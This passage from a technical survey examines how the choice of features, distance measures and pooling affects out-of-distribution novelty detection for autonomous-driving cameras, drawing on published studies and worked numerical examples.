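### One changed coordinate, or all of them

If an anomaly shifts one coordinate of a Gaussian frame by 5 standard deviations, it adds 25, on average, to the frame's squared distance from a stored frame. With d = 10 coordinates, the standard deviation of squared distances between ordinary frames is √80, or about 8.9, so the anomaly adds 2.8 standard deviations. With d = 1,000, random variation in the other 999 coordinates raises that standard deviation to 89, and the same anomaly adds only 0.28. If the score is the distance to one randomly chosen stored frame, the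 AUROC drops from about 0.9 to just under 0.6.

Measuring distance from the average training frame instead of a stored frame removes the stored frame's own variation and doubles the figure to 0.56 standard deviations, which is still far too little to set off an alarm.

The result reverses if the anomaly affects every coordinate. Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012), in *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, placed an outlier two standard deviations from the mean in each dimension of a Gaussian sample and found that it stood out more as they added dimensions. With unit variance in each of d dimensions, the outlier's squared distance from a random sample point averages 5d, against 2d for an ordinary point. The gap of 3d is 3.4 standard deviations of the ordinary squared distance when d = 10 and 34 when d = 1,000. They conclude that the main problem is irrelevant attributes, which can mask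 an outlier that is obvious in the relevant ones, rather than concentration itself.

More generally, shifting each of *m* coordinates by *a* standard deviations raises the squared distance by *m*·*a*²/√(8*d*) standard deviations. Extra features therefore help if the number that respond to the anomaly grows faster than the square root of the total. Powell (2022), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality*, found something similar for clustering. When the clusters were well separated, 23 of 24 measures for choosing the number of clusters were at least as sensitive in high dimensions as in low ones.

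### The exponent in the distance formula

Euclidean distance is one member of a family:

L_k(x, y) = (|x₁ − y₁|^k + … + |x_d − y_d|^k)^(1/k).

Setting k = 2 gives Euclidean distance and k = 1 gives Manhattan distance, the plain sum of the differences. Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim (2001), in *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, studied how k affects the relative contrast, which is the gap between the farthest and nearest distances divided by the nearest. For two uniformly distributed points, measured from the origin, the expected contrast approaches

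C · √(1/(2k + 1)) / √d,

where C is a constant. A smaller exponent gives more contrast, and Aggarwal and colleagues recommended Manhattan distance over Euclidean, and fractional exponents below 1 over both. On a data set of molecules, they counted how many near neighbours shared the class of the point they were neighbours to. The count was 998 with an exponent of 0.1, 683 with 1 and 405 with 2, against 140 for random picks.

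But by the same formula, contrast falls as 1/√d whatever k is, and going from k = 2 to k = 1 multiplies it by only 1.29. Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban (2020), in *Fractional norms and quasinorms do not help to overcome the curse of dimensionality*, tested the recommendation on 37 classification problems. Smaller exponents gave more contrast, but nearest-neighbour classifiers with exponents of 0.5, 1 and 2 did not perform significantly differently. Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025), in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, proved that for a broad class of distributions with independent coordinates, including the uniform and the normal, lengths concentrate exponentially fast in d, at a rate that no choice of exponent can push to zero. The proof assumes that coordinates don't fall too close to zero too often. For some distributions outside this class a small exponent does help, which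 may matter for network features that are zero on most inputs.

Contrast is the wrong quantity for a monitor anyway. The table shows how far two anomalies raise the distance from the mean of a 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, in standard deviations of the ordinary variation. (The figures use the sum before taking the root, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

| Exponent k | One coordinate shifted by 5 | Every coordinate shifted by 0.5 |
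|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The exponents that give the most contrast are the worst for detecting an anomaly in a single coordinate. In the limit of large k, the distance is just the largest difference in any coordinate. At a 5% false-alarm rate, this largest-difference rule catches the single-coordinate anomaly about 84% of the time, compared with 14% for Euclidean distance. When the anomaly is spread over every coordinate, the rule catches 18% of cases and Euclidean distance catches nearly all. Choosing an exponent therefore means guessing whether anomalies will affect few coordinates or many. On the molecules, where class presumably depends on many features, the largest-difference rule found 163 matches, barely more than random picks.

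### Frames that are near everything

High dimensions also distort which stored frames count as neighbours. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) counted how often each point in a data set appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always k. With 10,000 Gaussian points and k = 5, the distribution of counts was almost symmetrical in three dimensions, with a skewness of 0.118. The skewness rose to 2.055 in 20 dimensions and 19.210 in 100. In 100 dimensions, a few points, called hubs, were neighbours of very many others, while points called antihubs were neighbours of few or none.

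The reason lies in the squared distance from a new frame x to a stored frame s, which equals |x|² + |s|² − 2x·s. The first term is the same for every stored frame. In the Gaussian case, |s|² supplies a third of the variance of the other two terms, and it favours the stored frames closest to the centre, whatever x is. In three dimensions this hardly matters, because some of the 10,000 stored frames lie very close to x. In 100 dimensions none does, so the nearest stored frame is often one close to the centre.

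A nearest-neighbour score can therefore be too low or too high. An unfamiliar frame may score too low because its nearest neighbour is a hub that it doesn't resemble. An ordinary frame far from the centre, such as heavy rain at night, may score too high even though the store contains similar scenes, because those scenes are antihubs and also lie far from the centre. The uniform grey frame from a covered lens is the extreme case of a score that is too low. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, it sits at the centre, about 31.6 from a typical stored frame, while an ordinary new frame is about 44.7 away. Nearest-neighbour distance therefore gives the covered lens a lower novelty score than an ordinary view of the road, as density did.

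The effect is weaker in real data. Across 50 data sets, Radovanović and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the number of coordinates and the skewness of the counts. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) found hubs when they compared language models' internal representations by Euclidean distance, although the distances did not always concentrate.

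Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths, removes the |s|² term. Munyampirwa, Lakshman and Coleman (2025), in *Down with the Hierarchy*, recorded how often searches of large embedding collections visited each stored item. Visits became more uneven as the dimension grew under Euclidean distance, but were not dramatically uneven under cosine distance even with 1,536 dimensions. In Radovanović and colleagues' experiments, however, cosine avoided hubs for Gaussian data centred on the origin but not for uniform data between 0 and 1, which all lie to one side of the origin.

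### Counting the dimensions that matter

The problem is usually less severe than the number of coordinates suggests because real features are correlated. A data set may have thousands of coordinates but vary mainly along a few directions, whose number is called its effective or intrinsic dimension. In Radovanović and colleagues' collection, one set of handwritten digits had 216 coordinates and an estimated intrinsic dimension of 8.5, and a medical data set had 10,000 coordinates and an estimated intrinsic dimension of 23. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (Ting and Zhu, 2021) cites low intrinsic dimension as a possible reason why nearest-neighbour classifiers still work on such data.

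An engineer can estimate the effective dimension from the distances themselves, by drawing many random pairs of training frames and computing

d_eff = 2 · (mean of D²)² / (variance of D²).

For the standard Gaussian this gives 2 · (2d)²/(8d) = d. For a Gaussian whose independent directions have variances λ₁, …, λ_d, it gives (Σλ)²/Σλ², which is the number of directions with equal variance that would concentrate distances to the same degree. For example, 512 features with variance 1 in ten directions and 0.01 in the other 502 have an effective dimension of about 22.

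Other methods start from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance and the variance along each. One rule counts the directions with at least average variance, and another counts those with more than a tenth of the largest variance. Fractal dimension measures how fast the number of boxes needed to cover the data grows as the boxes shrink. These methods can give very different results, so an effective dimension is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it. For a data set of handwritten digits with 5,000 attributes, Mirkes and colleagues got 1,465 from the average-variance rule, 25 from the one-tenth rule and 2 from fractal dimension. For 13,233 photographs of faces, each described by 128 numbers, the same three methods gave 51, 57 and 19.

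A low effective dimension doesn't guarantee good detection either. In the example with 512 features, a shift of 5 standard deviations along one of the ten strong directions raises the squared distance by 2.8 standard deviations, as if the space had ten dimensions. An equally improbable shift along a weak direction raises it by only 0.03. Rescaling every direction to variance 1 gives the two shifts equal weight, but it brings the effective dimension back to 512, so either shift then raises the squared distance by 0.39 standard deviations.

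The child on the road is an example of the same effect in raw pixels. If sensor noise varied each pixel independently by 5 grey levels, the squared distance between two photographs of the same scene would have a standard deviation of about 39,000. The child adds 1.6 million to the squared distance, or 41 standard deviations. Turning the camera hides the child because it changes many pixels together and adds much more to the distance. A few strong but irrelevant directions of variation can make an unusual input harder to detect than hundreds of thousands of weak ones do.

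### Scores that use ranks

One family of remedies replaces raw distances with neighbour counts. A reverse-neighbour score counts the training frames that would have the new frame among their k nearest neighbours, whereas an ordinary nearest-neighbour score measures the new frame's distance to its own neighbours. A monitor can store each training frame's distance to its k-th neighbour in advance, then count the training frames that are closer to the new frame than to that neighbour. A low count signals an outlier. ODIN, an early method, uses this count directly, so it flags antihubs as outliers. A later method, AntiHub², reduces the problem by averaging a point's count with those of its neighbours.

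CFOF (Angiulli, 2019) scores a point x by growing every point's neighbourhood until x is among the k′ nearest neighbours of at least a fixed fraction ρ of the points. The score is the smallest k′/n at which this happens, where n is the size of the data set. In an example with 14 points, the outlier has to be among the nearest neighbours of three points, including itself. This first happens at k′ = 10, so its score is 10/14, or 0.71. Classical distance and density scores concentrate as the number of dimensions grows, but Angiulli proves that CFOF scores stay spread out in any number of dimensions, unless the data have the lowest possible kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) and so contain no outliers.

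Spreading out the scores still doesn't recover the lost signal. Angiulli also shows that in very high dimensions, for a given data set and ρ, a point's CFOF score depends only on how many standard deviations its squared distance from the mean is above or below the average squared distance. The frame with one coordinate shifted by 5 is 0.56 standard deviations above average, and roughly 29% of ordinary frames are further out. The covered-lens frame, at the centre, gets the lowest score.

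Ting and Zhu's Isolation Kernel also relies on ranks. It draws a small random sample of stored frames, assigns every frame to the closest one in the sample, and repeats this many times. The similarity of two frames is the share of rounds in which both go to the same sample frame. Ting and Zhu prove that the method can tell two distinct points apart in any number of dimensions, but a monitor must also separate the differences that matter from those that don't.

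When only a few of many coordinates are informative, the direct remedy is to measure distance in fewer coordinates. Zimek and colleagues point out that this is difficult because different outliers may show up in different attributes. A set of features chosen to reveal a child on the road may leave out those that would reveal fog.

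## How does the choice of features change which scenes look unusual?

A monitor computes its novelty score from the embedding alone, so a difference between frames that the embedding leaves out cannot affect the score. If two frames x and y have the same embedding, f(x) = f(y), then s(f(x)) = s(f(y)) for every scoring rule s. Suppose y is an empty road like thousands in the training data, and x is the same road with a child on it. If the embedding maps both to the same point, they get the same score, and neither a better distance function nor more training frames can change that.

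Some of this loss happens when the image is resized, before the network processes it. Encoders often take images of a small fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a 640 by 480 frame to that size reduces the child at 20 metres from 10 pixels wide and 25 tall to about 3.5 by 12. At 60 metres the child would be about 1 pixel wide and 4 tall, and the images of the two roads would be nearly identical.

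Usually the two embeddings still differ a little. If the child changes only features that barely vary across ordinary frames, the difference will be too small to detect with plain Euclidean distance, but a distance function that rescales each feature may reveal it. So an object can go undetected either because the feature extractor discards it or because the extractor makes its effect small compared with everything else.

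### Pixels and autoencoders

Raw pixels discard nothing, but a slight turn of the camera can still hide the child.

An autoencoder passes the whole frame through a narrow middle layer. Training usually minimises the squared pixel error, which falls most when the network encodes whatever affects many pixels. In the earlier example, leaving the child out of the rebuilt image would add 1.6 million to the squared error, while misplacing the road by three pixels would add 49 million. If the middle layer can encode only one of the two, the network tends to learn to encode the position of the road.

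Keser and colleagues trained autoencoders on Cityscapes and used their middle layers, of 128 to 1,024 numbers, as features. Across five ways of scoring, the AUROC ranged from 0.42 to 0.77 on Lost and Found, which contains real road hazards. It was only 0.52 to 0.63 on images with synthetic raindrops on the lens, which a person would notice at once.

Pomerleau instead used the autoencoder's reconstruction error as the score. This works if the network reconstructs unfamiliar objects badly, but Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) note in *AD4AD* that autoencoders often reconstruct them surprisingly well. In tests of nine common detectors on simulated and real driving images, with three weather transformations and four kinds of adversarial attack, detectors based on feature distance performed best and most consistently. Density-based detectors came close, while reconstruction-based detectors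 gave more variable results.

### The driving network's own layers

A monitor can also take its features from a layer of the network it checks. This is useful because if two frames produce identical values in that layer, everything the network computes from it is identical too, so the difference between the frames needs no alarm. For example, a robot whose network has learned to ignore the ceiling wouldn't stop for a black ceiling.

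But if the driving network's features are the same with and without the child, the car drives as though the road were empty. The monitor, which uses the same features, scores the scene as ordinary, so it fails in the same cases as the driving network. A separate encoder might detect the child, though it might also raise alarms about ceilings.

Keser and colleagues scored images by their distance to the nearest training images in the feature space of a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with a class such as road or car. The network was trained on Cityscapes. The AUROC, which would be 0.5 for guessing, was 0.68 on Lost and Found, 0.57 in heavy synthetic fog, 0.49 for artificially inserted objects and 0.42 for raindrops on the lens. GradNorm, a score based on the same network's gradients (how strongly an error signal would change its weights), reached 0.98 in the fog and 0.99 for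 the raindrops. Fog and raindrops clearly affected the network, but the distance between its features didn't capture this effect. For inserted objects, GradNorm did no better than distance, with an AUROC of 0.45.

### Feature collapse

Training for a task tends to remove information that the task doesn't need. When different inputs end up with the same or nearly the same features as a result, researchers call it feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a network learns to separate two round clouds of points in a plane. The network squeezes the whole plane almost onto a line, and a point from an empty region far from both clouds lands on top of one of them. No distance in the feature space can then flag the point as unusual, though any sensible distance in the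 original plane would.

Two classes need only a line because a classifier only has to determine which side of a boundary a point is on. A similar effect, called neural collapse, occurs with more classes. Late in training, the embeddings of each class converge on their class mean, and the C class means form the corners of a regular shape with C − 1 dimensions, as *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes. A classifier with the 19 classes of Cityscapes would therefore need only 18 dimensions, however many features it has. *Beyond the Class Subspace* reports that the loss of dimensions is particularly severe when all the training data come from a single domain. A car's training data, which show only roads, may well count as a single domain.

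Neural collapse describes the features of training images, so it doesn't by itself determine where an unfamiliar image's features will fall. But features that barely distinguish one truck from another may also fail to distinguish an unusual truck from ordinary ones. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses this link, measuring neural collapse to look for feature collapse. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that detectors miss simple geometric structures because features are concentrated in a few directions.

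*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) tested whether tighter classes help a monitor by adding CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls the embeddings of each class together, and found that OOD detection got worse. Researchers disagree about whether such collapse always does harm. *Don't Collapse Your Features* credits an earlier result by Haas and colleagues to early collapse after every embedding is rescaled to the same length. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites the same work as evidence that collapse hurts detection and that rescaling partly repairs the damage.

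Some training objectives reward collapse directly. Van Amersfoort and colleagues studied networks that pass their features to a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. Once the model fits the data, the part of the objective that training can still reduce is the logarithm of the determinant of K + σ²I, where K holds the similarities between training embeddings and σ² is the noise variance. With two training points of similarity k, the determinant is

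(1 + σ²)² − k².

If σ² = 0.01, the determinant of the covariance matrix for two points is 1.02 when the points are completely dissimilar (k = 0) and 0.02 when their features coincide (k = 1). Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving the features together, even though the Gaussian process can distinguish the points only if their features differ.

A developer wouldn't notice from a network's accuracy that its features had collapsed. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) trained two small networks on the same two-class problem. Both were about 99% accurate, even though the features of one had collapsed.

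### Trying to keep distances

The main remedy is to limit how far the network may shrink or stretch distances. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) and much related work impose a bi-Lipschitz constraint, which requires for every pair of inputs that

K_L · d_I(x, y) ≤ d_F(f(x), f(y)) ≤ K_U · d_I(x, y),

where d_I is a distance between inputs, d_F is a distance between features, and K_L and K_U are positive constants. The lower bound rules out collapse, since two different inputs can't have the same features. The upper bound prevents a tiny change in the input from moving the features a long way.

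Engineers can build such a network from residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input, so that f(x) = x + g(x). If g expands distances by at most a factor L, with L below 1, the layer keeps every distance at least 1 − L times its original size. Engineers keep L small by spectral normalization, which divides a layer's weights by the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With L = 0.9, one layer preserves at least a tenth of any distance, but ten layers guarantee only a ten-billionth. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) reports that, in practice, most such work gets better results by allowing L to exceed 1, where the guarantee no longer holds.

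The measured gains are still large. Van Amersfoort and colleagues compared two Gaussian-process methods, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against the house numbers of SVHN. Their AUROCs were 0.498 and 0.876 without the constraint, and 0.959 and 0.958 with it. Classification accuracy rose only from roughly 94% to 96%. But the constrained and unconstrained versions also used different network architectures, so the constraint may not account for all of the gains. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that the residual connections were mostly responsible for preventing collapse. Training the network to reconstruct its input as well did not prevent it.

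The constraint still requires someone to choose d_I, which *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes is difficult for high-dimensional data. If d_I is the Euclidean distance between pixels, the shifted road is about 7,000 from the stored frame and the road with the child is about 1,265 from it. After the embedding, the shifted road must be at least 7,000 · K_L away, and the road with the child can be at most 1,265 · K_U away. Unless K_U is more than about 5.5 times K_L, the shifted road stays further from the stored frame and so still looks more unusual than the road with the child.

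Keeping more information in the features can also make results worse. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* describes an experiment in which a network was trained on ordinary handwritten digits and tested on coloured ones. A design that forced the network to encode colour made its results worse. A monitor has to ignore some differences between frames, because otherwise it would treat every frame as novel.

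### Encoders trained without the driving task

Instead of repairing a task-trained network, engineers can train an encoder to tell images apart. In instance discrimination, every training image is its own class. The network gives each image an embedding v of length 1, and the probability that it assigns to image i is

P(i | v) = exp(v_i · v / τ) / Σ_j exp(v_j · v / τ),

where v_i is the stored embedding of image i and τ controls how sharply the probability favours the closest match. To do well, the network has to keep whatever distinguishes one street scene from thousands of others. Images that look alike are hard to separate, so they tend to end up close together.

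In *Scene Novelty Prediction from Unsupervised Discriminative Feature Learning*, Ranjbar, Yeh and colleagues trained such an encoder on 11,000 clear daytime images from BDD100k, a collection recorded mostly in San Francisco and New York. They then measured how far other images were from this set. Night images from the same collection were furthest away. Images from Karlsruhe in Germany, mostly in clear daylight, were closer than American images in cloud, rain, fog or snow. A novelty detector using these features might therefore raise few alarms on a sunny day in Karlsruhe, even though many of the road signs would differ from those in its training images.

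A later version, *Safety Monitoring of Neural Networks Using Unsupervised Feature Learning and Novelty Estimation* (Ranjbar, Hornauer and colleagues, 2022), compared instance discrimination with an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Both models were trained on clear daytime images and tested on recognising other conditions as novel. The AUROC for rain was 0.757 with instance discrimination and 0.612 with the autoencoder, compared with 0.690 and 0.640 for dusk or dawn, and 0.804 and 0.780 for night. The autoencoder scored closest to instance discrimination at night, probably because darkness changes almost every pixel, and furthest below it in rain. Some of the remaining errors come from the labels, since some images marked as rainy look like clear days and others marked as clear look wet.

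They also trained an encoder on 4,571 images without pedestrians and treated images with pedestrians as novel, which gave an AUROC of 0.726. The features may be responding partly to other differences between streets with and without pedestrians. When the encoder received several consecutive frames together with the driver's actions, such as slowing or turning, the AUROC rose to 0.792. People drive differently around pedestrians, so their actions carry information about the scene. But an automated car that failed to notice a pedestrian wouldn't slow down, so its monitor wouldn't have that clue.

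Vision foundation models learn from much larger collections, and their training objectives determine what their features leave out. DINO and its successors are trained partly to produce matching outputs for differently cropped and recoloured copies of an image, which discourages features that depend on colour and lighting. *The Constant Eye* (2026) tested DINOv3, a recent member of the family, on one driving scene under several visual appearances and found that DINOv3's features stayed nearly the same. A driving system built on these features should cope better with changing conditions, but a monitor that uses them may not detect the change.

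CLIP learned by matching 400 million images to their texts, so its features should capture what people write about. People presumably mention snow and nightfall more often than a plank in the left lane. Grounding DINO is a text-guided object detector that learned from images in which people had marked individual objects.

### One patch in 256

Many of these encoders divide an image into square patches, compute features for each, and combine them into one embedding for the whole frame. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 256 patches of 14 by 14. If the encoder averages their features and an obstacle changes one patch by Δ while leaving the others alone, the embedding changes by Δ/256. The child at 20 metres would cover only about a fifth of one patch. (Encoders that exchange information between patches can spread the obstacle's effect to others, so the loss may be smaller.)

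Averaging a feature over all patches shrinks a local change more than it shrinks ordinary variation. Suppose a feature varies independently from patch to patch with standard deviation σ. The average of 256 patches then has standard deviation σ/16. An obstacle that shifts one patch by 8σ shifts the average by σ/32, which is half of the average's standard deviation. A thin fog that shifts every patch by only 0.5σ shifts the average by 0.5σ, or eight of its standard deviations, so an alarm based on the average would detect the fog and miss the obstacle.

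Scoring each patch separately and keeping the highest score reverses this. To limit false alarms to 5% of frames, the threshold for a single patch has to be about 3.5σ above the mean. The obstacle's patch will nearly always score above that threshold, but only about a quarter of the foggy frames will have any patch that does. The pooling method therefore also affects whether the score is better at detecting concentrated or spread-out anomalies.

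Genilotti and colleagues tested eight methods that compare local features on AnoVox, a set of 1,850 frames from simulated road scenes. About 15% of the frames contain an object placed in a dangerous position. They ran most of the methods with four feature networks. PatchCore, which stores features of normal patches and measures the distance from each new patch to its nearest neighbour, had an image-level AUROC of 0.99 with all four. CFA, which also uses a store of normal patches, had an AUROC of 0.96 with WideResNet but 0.72 with DeiT-Small, a network of similar size. The choice of network also affected speed. PaDiM, which fits a Gaussian at each image position, took 24 seconds per image with WideResNet (AUROC 0.98) and 45 milliseconds with the much smaller MobileNet (AUROC 0.96).

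A monitor can give a frame a high score without finding the object. Genilotti and colleagues also measured how well the high-scoring pixels matched the object, using average precision, where 1 is perfect. PatchCore scored between 0.02 and 0.09, which they attribute to its store not recording where in the image each patch came from. It flagged frames that did contain anomalies but often gave high scores to the wrong places, so its success at flagging frames may depend partly on other features of these ten simulated scenes. Dinomaly, the best method for locating objects, scored 0.66 but tended to miss tiny or distant objects and had trouble on curved roads. Local scoring helps with small objects only down to about the size of a patch.

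### Nineteen encoders on the same streets

Keser and colleagues made what is still the most extensive comparison of features for driving. They computed embeddings with 19 versions of CLIP, DINO, DINOv2 and Grounding DINO, without training any of them further. They then compared new embeddings with those of the reference images using five scores: average cosine similarity to all of them, similarity to their mean, a one-class support vector machine (which draws a boundary around the normal data), a Gaussian mixture, and a normalizing flow (a network that models density, like Glow).

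In most tests, both the reference images and the ordinary test images came from Cityscapes. Besides Lost and Found and the synthetic fog, the test sets included Cityscapes images with lens flare, raindrops, or objects inserted by a generative model. Keser and colleagues also used ACDC, which contains images of real fog, night, rain and snow, with its clear-weather images as the reference. The table gives the FPR95 for the Gaussian mixture, which is the share of unusual frames that the monitor misses.

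| Encoder | Real objects | Inserted objects | Heavy synthetic fog | Drops on lens | Real rain | Real night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50x64 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Grounding DINO SwinB | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Grounding DINO SwinT | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

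In heavy fog, the monitor missed 84% of frames with DINOv2 and 10% with Grounding DINO SwinT, using the same reference images and type of score. SwinT was the best of the five encoders in fog but the worst on inserted objects, while CLIP was the best on real objects and in real rain. DINOv2's weakness in fog is consistent with the idea that its features are insensitive to appearance. However, its training data complicates this explanation because it included images from Cityscapes and ACDC, the collections used in the test.

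Training matters even when the architecture is identical. Keser and colleagues compared two copies of the ResNet-50 network, one trained by CLIP's method and the other trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large general collection. With a Gaussian mixture, the CLIP version had the higher AUROC on the obstacle dataset Lost and Found, 0.90 against 0.76. The ImageNet version was better in heavy fog, 0.92 against 0.85, and with raindrops on the lens, 0.94 against 0.85. An engineer's choice between the two would therefore depend on whether the tests covered obstacles or weather.

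The results for rain depended heavily on what the test set contained. With the same score, both versions of Grounding DINO detected every image with drops on the lens but missed more than half of the rain images from ACDC. Those images mostly show wet roads after the rain has stopped, with no drops in front of the camera. Even the best combination missed 36% of the images with light synthetic fog.

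Camera faults and settings are another source of variation. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) tested leading detectors designed for semantic shift on images taken under different real lighting and camera settings, and found that they did poorly. In tests with simulated sensor ageing, dirty lenses, bad weather and motion blur, every detector had weaknesses. Altering even one pixel could noticeably change a detector's performance, so a detector that overlooks fog may still react to a dead pixel.

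The results for objects also need some caution. Lost and Found matches the conditions of Cityscapes but shows different streets. Keser and colleagues compared its images with Cityscapes images rather than with images of the same streets without the hazard, so part of an encoder's score could come from the surroundings. Inserting objects into Cityscapes images avoids this problem, but the generative model may leave traces that a monitor can detect. On images from India, where both the objects and the surroundings differ, most encoders missed almost nothing.

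A novelty score can perform poorly even when the features contain the information needed to detect unusual scenes. With Grounding DINO SwinB, average cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.60 on the inserted objects, hardly better than guessing. The Gaussian mixture raised it to 0.76 and the normalizing flow to 0.99, and the share of missed frames fell from 83% to 2%. All three scores used the same embeddings, so the embeddings already contained the difference between ordinary and altered images. But the flow did worse than the Gaussian mixture with CLIP RN50x64 on real objects, where the share of missed frames was 37% with the flow and 23% with the mixture.

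## With the features fixed, how much does the distance function matter?

Keser and colleagues' scores gave very different results on the same embeddings because each score is based on a different assumption about how the training data are distributed in feature space. A frame that is far outside the training data under one formula can be exactly average under another.

### The formulas and what they assume

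Let z = f(x) be the embedding of a new frame, z₁, …, z_n the stored embeddings, and μ their mean. The simplest score is the Euclidean distance from the mean:

d(z) = |z − μ|.

Euclidean distance gives a one-unit difference the same weight in every feature, which makes sense only if the training data vary about equally in every direction.

Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity:

d(z) = 1 − (z · μ) / (|z| |μ|).

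Cosine distance assumes that the length of an embedding is uninformative and that the zero point of the feature space is meaningful, since adding a constant to every feature changes the angles. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the cosine distance to the nearest class mean on driving scenes, on the grounds that DINOv2 features encode meaning in their direction and have too many dimensions for reliable density estimates.

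Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much the training data vary in each direction. The usual version groups the training data by class:

d²(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where μ_c is the mean of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the training embeddings after subtracting each one's class mean. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write the distance to one class as a sum over the principal directions of Σ,

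a₁²/λ₁ + a₂²/λ₂ + … + a_d²/λ_d,

where a_i is the frame's deviation from the class mean along direction i and λ_i is the variance there. A small deviation therefore counts heavily in a direction where training frames hardly vary. The formula assumes that every class is a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. There is a practical reason for sharing one covariance matrix. With 1,024 features and 1,000 training images per class, the covariance matrix of a single class has no inverse, because 1,000 points can't vary in 1,024 independent directions.

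Relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts d₀²(z), the squared distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data regardless of class:

d_rel(z) = min over c of [d_c²(z) − d₀²(z)].

This is a likelihood ratio with the whole training set as the background. It assumes that what matters is whether a frame fits some class better than it fits the training data in general. If a feature is independent of the others and has the same distribution in every class, it contributes equally to both terms and cancels. Fog that changed only such features would not change the score. If the monitor treats all road frames as one class, the two terms are identical and every frame scores zero.

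A nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest stored embedding, z_(k):

r_k(z) = |z − z_(k)|.

The nearest-neighbour score assumes that nearby embeddings come from similar frames, but nothing about the shape of the training data. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, first scale every embedding to length 1. The squared distance between two embeddings is then twice their cosine distance, so both distances give the same neighbours. The score also gives a rough density estimate, since the density around z is roughly proportional to k/(n · r_k^m), where m is the dimension of the space. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) instead averages the distances to the k closest local features of a segmentation network. In its comparison of several distance functions, Euclidean distance worked best.

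The remaining scores model the density and use −log p(z). A Gaussian mixture adds up J Gaussian clouds with weights π_j, means m_j and covariances S_j:

p(z) = π₁ N(z; m₁, S₁) + … + π_J N(z; m_J, S_J).

A mixture with only one cloud ranks frames in the same order as Mahalanobis distance from a single mean. For a normalizing flow g, which works on embeddings as Glow does on images, the score is

−log p(z) = ½ |g(z)|² − log |det J_g(z)| + constant,

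where J_g is the matrix of derivatives of g. The mixture assumes that a few Gaussian clouds describe the data well. A flow can fit much more complicated shapes but needs enough data to learn them.

### A ball and a dark road

Suppose an encoder outputs two independent Gaussian features. The first is brightness, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10 over the training frames. The second measures the presence of a small object, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Frame B shows a ball on a road in ordinary light and has features (100, 4). Frame D shows a dark, empty road and has features (60, 0). Each threshold in the table flags 1% of ordinary frames. The figures in the last two rows are approximate because they depend on which 10,000 training frames are stored.

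| Score | Threshold | Frame B (ball) | Frame D (dark) | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance from the mean | 25.8 | 4 | 40 | D |
| Cosine distance, as an angle | 1.5° | 2.3° | 0° | B |
| Mahalanobis distance | 3.03 | 4 | 4 | both |
| Distance to the nearest stored frame | 0.4 | 1 | 2.7 | both |
| Distance to the 1,000th nearest | 13 | 4 | 27 | D |

Brightness varies so much that it almost entirely determines the Euclidean threshold, and the ball's 4-unit deviation falls far below it. Cosine distance misses the dark road because (60, 0) points in the same direction as the mean, (100, 0). Mahalanobis distance divides each deviation by that feature's standard deviation, so both frames score 4.

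With k = 1, the nearest-neighbour score flags both frames because few training frames resemble either. With k = 1,000, the neighbourhood has to include a tenth of the training data. Around the dark road, it has to extend from a brightness of 60 to about 87. The ball needs a radius of only 4, while an ordinary frame near the edge of the brightness range needs 13, so the ball no longer stands out.

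Mahalanobis distance has the advantage of not changing with a feature's units, but it doesn't score the ball as more unusual than the darkness. An engineer whose car drives well in the dark might prefer cosine distance, which wouldn't raise an alarm in every tunnel.

### When long embeddings look unusual

Real embeddings are rarely as well behaved as these two features. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested Mahalanobis distance on 44 networks that classify ImageNet photographs. One of their test sets was NINCO, a collection of images cleaned of any that belong to ImageNet's classes. On NINCO, a SwinV2-B network with a classification accuracy of 87.1% had an FPR95 of 58.2%. A ViT-B network trained with the augreg recipe was slightly less accurate, at 84.5%, but had an FPR95 of only 31.3%.

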